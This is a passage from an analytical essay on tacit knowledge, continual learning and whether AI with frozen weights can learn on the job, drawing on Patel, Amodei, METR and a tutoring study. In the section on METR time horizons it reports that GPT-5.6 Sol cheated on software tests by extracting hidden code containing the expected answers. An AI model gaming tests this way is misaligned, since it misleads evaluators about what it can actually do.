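- *Causal systematicity*: a single mechanism must produce the answers to all inputs of the same kind, such as every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs of the same kind must share some property inside the network that sends them to the same mechanism.

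Researchers can test for causal systematicity by interfering with the network. If one mechanism handles all questions about the Eiffel Tower's location, altering it should change the answers to all of them without affecting answers about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network has memorised its sentences one by one, the change should affect only one of them.

Davies concluded that neural networks which spread their representations over many units fail the condition of syntactic structure. The pattern of activity for a word varies with its context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Without a property common to all these patterns, nothing ensures that they reach the same mechanism, so the network cannot be causally systematic.

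Budding replies that the condition does not require an identical property, only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together so that the same mechanism can process them. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists.

Her evidence that this happens comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the activity inside the model until it no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. These parts included modules in the middle layers that seemed to take in a subject and return stored facts about it. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights in one of these modules so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to other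 wordings of the same fact and mostly left unrelated facts alone. This is roughly what one would expect of a causally systematic network on Davies's account.

Some edits did not spread to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. When Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work, they found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the model keeps the fact. A fact may also be spread over several layers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary for these reasons. She also leaves open whether such states count as "knowledge" in any stronger sense.

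Budding makes a good case against Davies's objection, but it has less bearing on know-how. Anyone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can say so, so a person's knowledge of this is explicit. Davies uses "tacit" to describe how a system holds a rule, while Polanyi uses it for what a person cannot put into words. A closer test would be to find and alter whatever makes a model's payment reminders tactful. If all the reminders became blunt and the model's arithmetic stayed the same, the model would hold something like the bookkeeper's skill tacitly, in Davies's sense.

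### What learning from examples requires

People who hold this view accept that a system can learn a behaviour from examples only if the behaviour leaves a record. If the loan clerk also reacts to how applicants sound on the phone and the file contains nothing about the call, no amount of training on the files will reproduce her judgement. The private conversations of Collins's physicists are likewise missing from a language model's training text.

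Learning from examples also requires enough of them. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of file, and the network needed six of them. Thirty such facts would allow more than a billion, and any lender sees only a tiny fraction of these. The network has to treat new files like the most similar ones it has seen, and the unusual files that matter most are likely to have the fewest precedents. Larger collections of examples reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

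Finally, someone or something must be able to recognise success. Chuma and colleagues recount that Polanyi thought even seeing a problem requires an unspoken sense of what would solve it, while Simon replied that it is enough to have a way of generating possible solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. In some recent theorem-proving systems, much as Simon suggested, a trained network proposes steps and a separate program checks the proof. Chuma and colleagues point out that these systems still depend on tacit judgement, because the checker only verifies the finished proof. The judgement about which steps are worth trying stays in the network's weights, where nobody can state it. This is a fair description, but it supports the view that machines can have know-how without anyone making it explicit.

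Few tasks have a test as clear as a proof checker. It is hard to judge whether a tactful payment reminder worked, for example, because a customer who pays might have paid anyway, and one who takes his business elsewhere may never say why. Without a clear test, developers often treat the expert's behaviour as the correct answer, so the system also learns the expert's errors.

In the loan example, the error measure counts every disagreement with the clerk as a mistake by the network, even when the clerk is wrong. If she judges 90 files in 100 correctly, a network that copied her perfectly would also get 90 right. If her mistakes are random slips, training on thousands of files may average them out, and the network could become slightly more accurate than she is. But if she always sets aside applications from one part of town for no good reason, a network that sees the addresses will learn that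 pattern too. Budding gives the similar example of a system that learns from repeated stereotypes that doctors are male.

A network can also learn a regularity that no expert would use. Budding describes an image classifier, studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), that recognised some horses by a watermark on the photographs. All the horse pictures in its training set had one, as did those in the test set, which came from the same collection, so the classifier's high score hid the problem.

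The lender could avoid copying the clerk by training the network on records of which borrowers repaid their loans. But repayment takes years to observe, and nobody can observe it for applicants the lender turned down. If the lender had refused everyone in one part of town because the clerk was suspicious of it, the records would contain no repayments from there that could show she was wrong.

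## The view that general AI must learn on the job

A network trained on the loan clerk's past decisions copies her judgement as it was when training ended. If fraudsters change their methods the following month, she can notice and adjust, but the network keeps sorting files by the old pattern. People who hold this third view mostly accept that machines can learn know-how from examples. They think the main obstacle to general AI is that machines stop learning before they are put to use.

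### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for this view in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, a June essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated them five out of ten, and could not get them to improve as his human editors had. His argument has four premises:

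1. Workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.
2. A language model loses what it has picked up when the session ends, and starts the next one with the abilities it had on the first day.
3. Written instructions cannot replace practice, because they capture only part of what practice teaches.
4. Further training does not fill the gap, because someone would have to build a practice environment for each part of the job.

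Patel concluded that models could do many of the tasks in an office job but could not work as employees. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

Patel illustrated the third premise with saxophone lessons. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. When she fails, the teacher improves the notes for the pupil after her. Patel thinks no child would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

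His other examples came from his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but they were bad again at the start of the next session. The coding tool Claude Code summarized long sessions, and afterwards it often undid an improvement that had taken some effort, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

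These are one user's experiences with models from the first half of 2025, and the saxophone example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. The pupils are beginners, whereas a capable model is more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band. A page of notes on the band's tempos and who takes which solo would help her a great deal, because she already has the skill to use it. The third premise is strong when a skill is missing from the weights, and weaker when the model lacks only local facts. Patel's essay-writing falls in between, because the model could write but lacked a feel for his style, which he found easier to show than to describe.

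The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the fourth premise in a comment on Patel's essay. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models can learn the same way, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience. He said they were improving at both. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

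Patel did not expect the obstacle to last long. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave even odds of this kind of learning by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI programmers would by then be speeding up the research. Patel expected the effects to be large, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs. Greenblatt added that the effects might come more slowly if learning from each experience took a lot of computing power.

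### Others who see a missing ability

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning. In November 2025 he gave Patel a broader diagnosis: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If he is right, letting a model change its weights every night would not be enough. A bookkeeper who is told once that a customer hates being phoned will probably guess how the customer feels about a visit. A model that generalises badly might need to be told separately about phone calls, visits and text messages. This is close to Greenblatt's point about how much a model learns from each experience.

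Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that an agent should be like an employee or intern one would hire. He said the agents of October 2025 could not do that work. Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that if developers were close to a system that learned like a person, they would have little reason to train skills into models one at a time.

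Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer he thought human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was solving, and learn new material without overwriting the old. In most research on the subject, people still prepare the data and decide when one task ends and the next begins. The building-supplies firm would not do that for its software. If an annoyed customer sent an email, the software would have to work out which earlier decision had annoyed him.

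The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, accepts the diagnosis but expects models to transform the economy even if they never learn continually. His prediction is compatible with Patel's view of general AI but conflicts with Patel's forecast for office jobs.

### The zero for memory in "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to quantify the gap between current AI and AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, and count each as 10% of the total score.

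| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

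Retrieval here means drawing on what the model learned in training, and storage means retaining something new. Storage has three parts. Associative memory (4%) includes linking names to faces, following a user's preferences without a reminder, and carrying out a procedure learned earlier. Meaningful memory (3%) covers the gist of stories, films and past conversations. Verbatim memory (3%) covers exact material such as a phone number or a limerick. In a typical test, the model receives the material, goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then has to recall the material in a new session without external tools.

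Under these conditions a model with fixed weights cannot store the phone number. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, finds the zero unsurprising for this reason. The zero confirms that training had stopped, which nobody disputed, and any later model with fixed weights and no other form of memory would also get zero. The result can be very different with an outside store. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which describes one such store, reports 95.6% on a test of recall from past conversations, though the figure comes from the store's developers.

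Hendrycks and colleagues justify the rule by calling long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning ways of using a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that feeding a model everything it has ever seen takes a lot of computation, overloads its attention, and fails on work that builds up over weeks. Psychologists likewise take away a patient's diary before testing his memory. Excluding such aids makes sense for diagnosing a weakness, but less clearly for deciding whether a system can do a job, since employers let people use diaries.

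The storage tests also miss most of Patel's complaint. They measure whether the model can recall a story or follow steps it was told, but none measures whether it has improved at a task through practice. A system could get a perfect score and still write as clumsily in Patel's style after six months as on the first day.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to averaging the scores, because strength in some abilities can hide failure in others. Under a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, both models would score zero overall. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

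In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja argues that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except memory storage, which he expects to require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Full marks on the other nine abilities would total only 90%, so such a model would need more than half the marks for memory storage.

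The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, reported newer models' results on a dashboard of other benchmarks in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In September 2026, the head of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

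### Can a system learn to learn by imitation?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long argued that machines should learn from the consequences of their own actions. A narrower argument from 2026 is that no system can acquire the process of continual learning by imitating something that learns continually. This argument applies to language models because they learn mostly by imitating human writing.

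The argument uses a network that learns the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random moves and becomes expert over a million rounds of practice, each of which changes its weights a little. Developers then train a second network to predict the first one's next move from a record of the whole process, and freeze the second network's weights. The second network may be able to play like the beginner or like the expert. To reproduce the improvement, however, it would have to do with fixed weights everything that a million weight changes did in the first. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs and find the learning procedure itself, but a real one can only learn the fixed calculation that best fits the recorded moves.

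By the same reasoning, a language model can write like someone who has never studied a branch of mathematics, or like someone who has studied it for a month, but it cannot do that month of learning itself. Supporters of the argument also doubt that a frozen model could understand, criticise and extend a science unlike anything in its training, even with the whole textbook in its context window. They have no experiment to support this judgement.

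In-context learning is the obvious counterexample. Laskin and colleagues (2022) ran something like the Breakout experiment. They trained a network on records of reinforcement learning systems getting better at simple tasks. With its weights frozen, the network then improved at new tasks of the same kind. Sceptics suspect that it had learned to recognise which of a familiar family of tasks it faced. That would explain the result without any general ability to learn, and the network would then stop improving on tasks too different from its training examples.

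Another objection is that a model could keep learning even though in-context learning runs out. The model would learn what it can in context, the software would turn this into training material, further training would put it into the weights, and the cycle would start again. Supporters of the argument allow that such a loop might work, but say that the learning would then come from the software that retrains the network. With this concession, the argument is weak against general AI as a whole, because a company could build the loop around a model that started as an imitator.

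A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that developers now train models with a good deal of reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Another reader replied that reinforcement learning cannot turn an imitator into a continual learner, which has to be trained as one from the start. Both comments miss the weak point of the Breakout argument, which is that it relies on the second network's weights being frozen. The argument would apply just as well to a frozen network that had learned everything by trial and error, so it is an argument against freezing, and imitation matters less to it than its supporters suggest.

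### Which premises depend on the weights

Patel's first premise is about people and implies nothing about how a machine should store what it learns. His second is true of the weights, but whether it is true of the whole system depends on what the harness saves. His conclusion does not require changes to the weights. By his own test, an AI video editor would succeed if after six months it understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would, even if it did so by relying on a good enough set of notes. Only the third premise, that writing cannot replace practice, supports the step from "the system must improve" to "the weights must change". Even if that premise is true, a harness could save worked examples instead of instructions.

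The view that general AI must learn on the job therefore covers two claims. The first is that general AI has to get better at a job by doing it, by whatever means. This is hard to deny, because earlier training can't include what a particular firm will learn next year. The second is that the improvement has to take place inside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues build a version of this second claim into their memory test, and the imitation argument is meant to prove a version of it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who think that longer contexts may be enough.

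A trial at the building-supplies firm could refute the second claim. The firm would take on a new bookkeeper and a system with frozen weights on the same day, and give both the same work and the same corrections for six months. It would have to keep the same version of the model throughout, since a newer one might do better without having learned anything at the firm. At the end, both would handle new cases, including some that call for tact. If the system had improved as much as the bookkeeper, and fell back to its first-day level when the firm wiped its notes, then lasting learning would not need changes to the weights. This result would settle the matter only for bookkeeping. If the imitation argument is right, the system would still stop improving long before a person did in work far from anything in its training data.

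High recall scores would not be enough to show that a system can learn on the job. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that agents that retrieve stored information well do not necessarily reason well about it. The claim that general AI must learn on the job would be wrong only if a system that did not improve after training could match experienced staff at firms it had never seen, including on matters that arose later.

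## The view that long context and written notes are enough

People who hold the fourth view think a model with fixed weights starts every session in roughly the position of an experienced bookkeeper who has just moved to a new firm. She already knows how to do the work, and she can get much of the information she lacks about the firm by reading the files and asking questions. On this view, training has given the model the skills, and the harness can supply the information in seconds. If the skills aren't good enough, the developer will probably release a better model within months, and the new model can read the same files. A firm using these models would then have a system that improves on the job, although nothing that happens there changes the weights.

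Frozen weights may even be an advantage. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, warned that the safety tests developers run before release may not be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

### What Amodei has said

Amodei defended part of this view on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcribed in Singju Post 2025). He argued that AI would have a very large effect on the economy even if nobody solved continual learning. He imagined ten million Nobel-calibre scientists who could not absorb any new information, and said they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. His argument is about impact, and AI with the same limitation would still fall short of general AI.

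He also pointed out that models learn within the context window, and he saw no reason why the window could not hold 100 million words, which he said is roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He thought a window that long would fill many of the gaps, though not all.

In February 2026 he told Patel that a million tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) could amount to days of human learning. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He said that this, together with the broad skills that come from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't sure, and added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

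Patel repeated his complaint that he could not help models get better at a job. Amodei replied that users of Anthropic's coding agent seldom complain that it is new to their company. Patel thought this was because a programming project's code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that, if so, the model was getting just by reading everything that a new programmer needs to learn on the job.

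Amodei's answer is a good one for programming. But Patel's explanation also implies that the obstacle in other jobs is a lack of records, which better models alone would not fix. Bookkeeping is in between, because the ledger records the firm's payments very well but gives little information about the reasons for them.

Patel also asked why context windows had grown so little since 2023, when they reached 128,000 tokens. (Transformer puts the longest at one to two million.) Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem. Developers have to train the model on longer texts and keep intermediate results for the whole text in their chips' memory while the model runs. Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years an AI video editor would be as good as a human one after six months on the job.

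### Notes, and a new model every few months

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, describes how such a system might work. When the model finishes a task, it writes some short memories, for example that the company prefers to communicate in German, and the harness puts these in the context window of every later session. The model also writes detailed documentation, which stays on disk until a later session needs it.

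The memories gradually fill the window. If the window holds $C$ tokens, a task needs $T$ of them and the model adds $m$ tokens of memories a day, there is room for

$$D = \frac{C - T}{m}$$

days. The essay supposes a window of 1,000,000 tokens, tasks that need 500,000, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories, which gives 50 days. By then a new model might be out, with a longer window and a better ability to compress what the old one wrote. The author made up these numbers and considers them pessimistic. At 1,000 tokens a day the space would last 500 days. So space is probably not the main difficulty, at least where most of the detail can go into the documentation.

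Writing good memories is harder, because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and predict how that copy will respond to a note. The author found that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant notes. The essay suggests training models to write and use notes with reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and fresh copies would then use them on further tasks, mostly similar ones but about a tenth unrelated. The reward would depend on the scores from all the tasks, minus a penalty for long memories. The unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this training method.

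The essay also claims that if a new model arrived every day or every hour, the process would amount to continual learning. That would be true if each new model's training included the lessons of the job. But in the essay's main proposal, those lessons stay in the notes, and the new weights come from the developer's general training. The model that arrives after 50 days might be better at bookkeeping, but all its information about the firm would still come from the notes. One reader suggested publishing documentation online so that the next model would train on it. That could work for someone who writes free software, but a firm could hardly publish its customers' payment habits.

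### One invoice rule

Suppose a roofing contractor buys from the building-supplies firm and wants a separate invoice for each building site, because it bills each site's materials to a different client. The firm's other customers get one invoice a month. The owner explains this to the system one Monday.

In-context learning is enough for the rest of that session. The model computes each word of its output from the text in the window, so the owner's explanation can affect every invoice it prepares. But as the session gets longer, the explanation becomes a smaller part of that text. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes a software blogger's tests of Claude Sonnet and GPT-5, in which the models became less consistent as the context grew. In one test, the model was more likely to miss information in the middle of the context. These tests come from a single blogger, so they are weak evidence about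 how large the effect is.

When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise the session so far and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary might reduce the rule to "roofing contractor: separate invoices", with no mention of sites, and the model might then send an invoice for every delivery. Patel's complaint that Claude Code undid his improvements was about this kind of loss. In a long job the model will later summarise the summary, and may then be unable to recover the missing detail.

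A note can carry the rule into Tuesday's session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats notes and compaction as the same thing, since in both the model passes compressed information to a fresh copy of itself. Notes are harder to write well than compaction summaries, though, because they have to be useful for tasks nobody has thought of yet, not only the current one. The model might leave the rule out because it looks like a detail of Monday's work. It might also write the rule too broadly, as "customers want one invoice per site", and start splitting every customer's invoices.

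After a year the store may hold thousands of notes, too many to load every time, so the harness has to search it, typically for notes that resemble the current request in wording or meaning. The request "Bill the roofing contractor" will probably bring up the right note. "Bill everything we delivered last week" names no customer, so the search may miss the note even though some of those deliveries went to the roofing contractor. The bookkeeper doesn't have this problem, because seeing the contractor's name on a delivery slip reminds her of the rule.

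Finally, the model could save a procedure, such as a short program that prepares the invoices and groups this contractor's deliveries by site. The rule then applies every time without anyone having to remember it, but this also makes it easy to overlook when it goes out of date. If the contractor later asks for one invoice a month like everybody else, the system might update its note while the program goes on splitting the invoices until somebody remembers that it also contains the rule.

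### METR's time horizons

The best evidence for this view is how much models with frozen weights can already do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. It fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the model's 50% time horizon.

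*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. That November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

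All these models worked with fixed weights, so fixed weights do not confine a model to short tasks. But the horizon grew because developers kept training new models, which fits the essay's picture of progress through frequent releases. We can infer little from this growth about whether a single model gets better the longer it works somewhere, because METR's tasks are self-contained and what a model learns in one does not help it with the next.

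METR warns against relying on its highest figures. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier set were designed to take 16 hours or more. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

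Early growth in time horizons may also look more impressive than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the further criticism that succeeding half the time is a low standard. If the curve's $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only at tasks of up to 4 hours, and an employer might well want more than 80%.

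### Outsiders and insiders

Sceptics reply that METR's tasks need little local background. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score all of the tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, and few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a real job it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

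METR's human completion times also come largely from outsiders. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes most of the original tasks as taking human contractors eight hours or less. In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR compared contractors with a software project's maintainers and found that the contractors took several times longer to resolve the same issues. If contractors took five times as long, a model with a 15-hour horizon would be doing work that takes an insider three hours.

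The comparison also shows roughly how much familiarity helps, although some of the maintainers may simply have been better programmers. A model would start out as unfamiliar with the project as the contractors were, but it can read the code and history far faster than they can. How much this narrows the gap depends on how much of the maintainers' knowledge is written down.

OpenAI's internal figures are less impressive than METR's. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. So the task length at which they succeeded half the time was under four hours, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real research,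 and that the gap is growing.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from missing local knowledge. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in other ways, and success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. In March, those rates were 23% and 13%. Success rates can evidently rise fast without any model learning continually, as people who hold this view would expect.

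### What a longer window would cure

Suppose the context window could hold every email, invoice and recorded conversation from the firm's last three years. The harness would not need to compact anything or search for notes, so nobody would have to decide in advance what to keep. The owner's full explanation of the invoice rule would be in the window. But the model would still have to connect last week's deliveries with something the owner said two years ago, so a longer window solves the problem of cues only if the model uses all of it well.

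Accuracy over long texts is therefore the more basic problem, and a longer context window does not solve it. Amodei said that accuracy may drop when developers train a model on short texts and people then use it on long ones. If that is the whole explanation, training on longer texts should help, though Patel suggested that the same computing power would then cover fewer examples.

A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes another approach, called recursive language models, in which the model searches a long text with code and runs copies of itself on parts of it. The reader reports that this improved results even on texts that fit in the context window, but took several times as long with GPT-5. The method also brings back the need for a cue, since the model has to know what to search for.

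An outdated rule would be a problem in a context window of any size. The window would contain both the contractor's old request and its new one, and the model would have to treat the new one as replacing the old. Dates would help, and so would having both requests in the window at once, which a search of the notes can't guarantee.

A longer context window could help most with skills that nobody can put into words, because it has room for examples as well as notes. It could hold several hundred of the bookkeeper's reminders along with the customers' replies, and the model might learn her tact from them. But in-context learning may not be enough to replace practice.

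Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's newer tasks included asking models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models' attempts as borderline. Researchers find it hard to put into words how they judge which tests are worth running. To see whether long context can supply that judgement, METR could fill a model's context window with every proposal its staff had ever accepted or rejected, and check whether the model, with its weights unchanged, then designed a test they wanted to use.

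## Whether records of expert work hold what experts cannot say

Such a test could succeed only if the proposals carry traces of the judgement behind them, just as a machine could learn the bookkeeper's tact from her reminders only if that tact shows in the wording. People who think machines can learn know-how from examples assume that most skilled work leaves such traces.

### What interviews left out

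In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. According to *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024), these programs helped diagnose diseases and make loan recommendations but had limited commercial success. One reason was that many experts, like the loan clerk, could not state their rules. The work was also slow, because someone had to sort the answers and put them into a usable form, and practice could change in the meantime.

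*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that interviews employees one by one about a company's data table. In 864 simulations, it recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without questioning the one specialist directly. The employees were also language models, though, and could state each fact they knew. The agent can help a large firm find out who knows what, but it would not help a clerk who doesn't know why she stopped at a file.

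### Guidance drawn from tutors' replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between asking experts and studying their work. It uses 700 conversations, collected by Wang and colleagues (2024), in which tutors teach maths to children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. An expert teacher later wrote the reply he or she would have given instead. Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps, each with a list of options: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

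Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. The version of its guidance that they later used with novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort at the start, asking questions that help the child find the mistake, and ending with encouragement. GPT-4o also wrote one set of guidance without seeing any conversations, and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

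The researchers then recruited adults online who had never tutored maths. Each read one kind of guidance or none, looked at three example replies, and replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Each group's result is the expert's average score minus the novice's on the same mistakes, adjusted for differences such as age and education.

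| Guidance the novices read | Novices | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group came 0.517 points closer to the experts than the group that read the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the last group and the experts runs from −0.78 to 0.61, which is too wide to show that a few minutes of reading made novices as good as experts.

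The advantage was mainly in caring, at 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of replies in the last group opened with a phrase like "Good try", compared with about 40% among novices whose guidance GPT-4o had written without conversations. The interviewed experts' framework included encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. A novice is more likely to praise the child if told to begin that way. So part of the gain may come from clearer instructions, and any teacher could have said "start with a kind word" if asked for a single piece of advice.

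Cho and colleagues ran several checks on whether GPT-4o had merely copied the experts' style. In these checks, GPT-4o itself replied to 122 mistakes it had not seen when writing the guidance. The scores now also covered how human a reply sounded. When GPT-4o used the guidance from conversations, its replies scored 0.25 points higher than when it used the experts' three steps, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

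As a check, the researchers varied the number of conversations used to produce the guidance. Guidance drawn from one to three conversations gave erratic results, below or near the experts' level. With more conversations, the scores rose above that level and then flattened out. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was learning how teachers decide, but it is weak evidence, since a model that was only picking up their tone would also improve with more examples. A better reason to rule out simple copying is that GPT-4o wrote its replies from the written steps, without seeing the teachers' sentences.

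Another check replaced the guidance drawn from conversations with advice from elsewhere. Tips for writing tutors scored 0.26 to 0.59 points lower, and changing words such as "writing" to "problem-solving" did not close the gap. But two sets of general tips on correcting students, from college websites, did about as well overall as the guidance. They scored at least as high for caring and 0.40 to 0.60 points lower for usefulness. In a rerun where GPT-4o could search all 420 conversations set aside for this purpose, its guidance beat the general tips overall, again because it scored higher for usefulness.

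People wrote those college tips, so teachers have already put the caring part of good tutoring into words. The extra usefulness is better evidence that the conversations contained something specific to teaching maths. But this advantage is over general advice, and the three steps from the maths tutors' interviews were not significantly less useful.

GPT-4o wrote the guidance and also marked the replies, so it may favour replies that follow its own advice. Grok, a model from another company, gave similar results when it rescored them. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths also rated 40 replies without knowing which group they came from. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Bias in GPT-4o's marking is therefore only a small concern for the caring result, but a larger one for the usefulness result,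 which matters more here.

The 40 replies also ranged widely in quality, from novices' to experts'. A scorer can agree with human raters on such a mixed set and still be wrong about a half-point difference between group averages. Cho and colleagues used the human ratings to check the scorer but not to repeat the comparison between groups. The scores also could not show whether a child learned more, because no child received the replies.

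The result was less clear with newer models. When the researchers repeated the reply-writing study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance drawn from conversations again beat the experts' three steps, but it was not significantly better than guidance the models wrote without seeing any conversations. Perhaps these models had already learned from their training text what GPT-4o had to get from the transcripts. If so, they still learned it from records, though not from records of these teachers.

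### Support chats with outcomes attached

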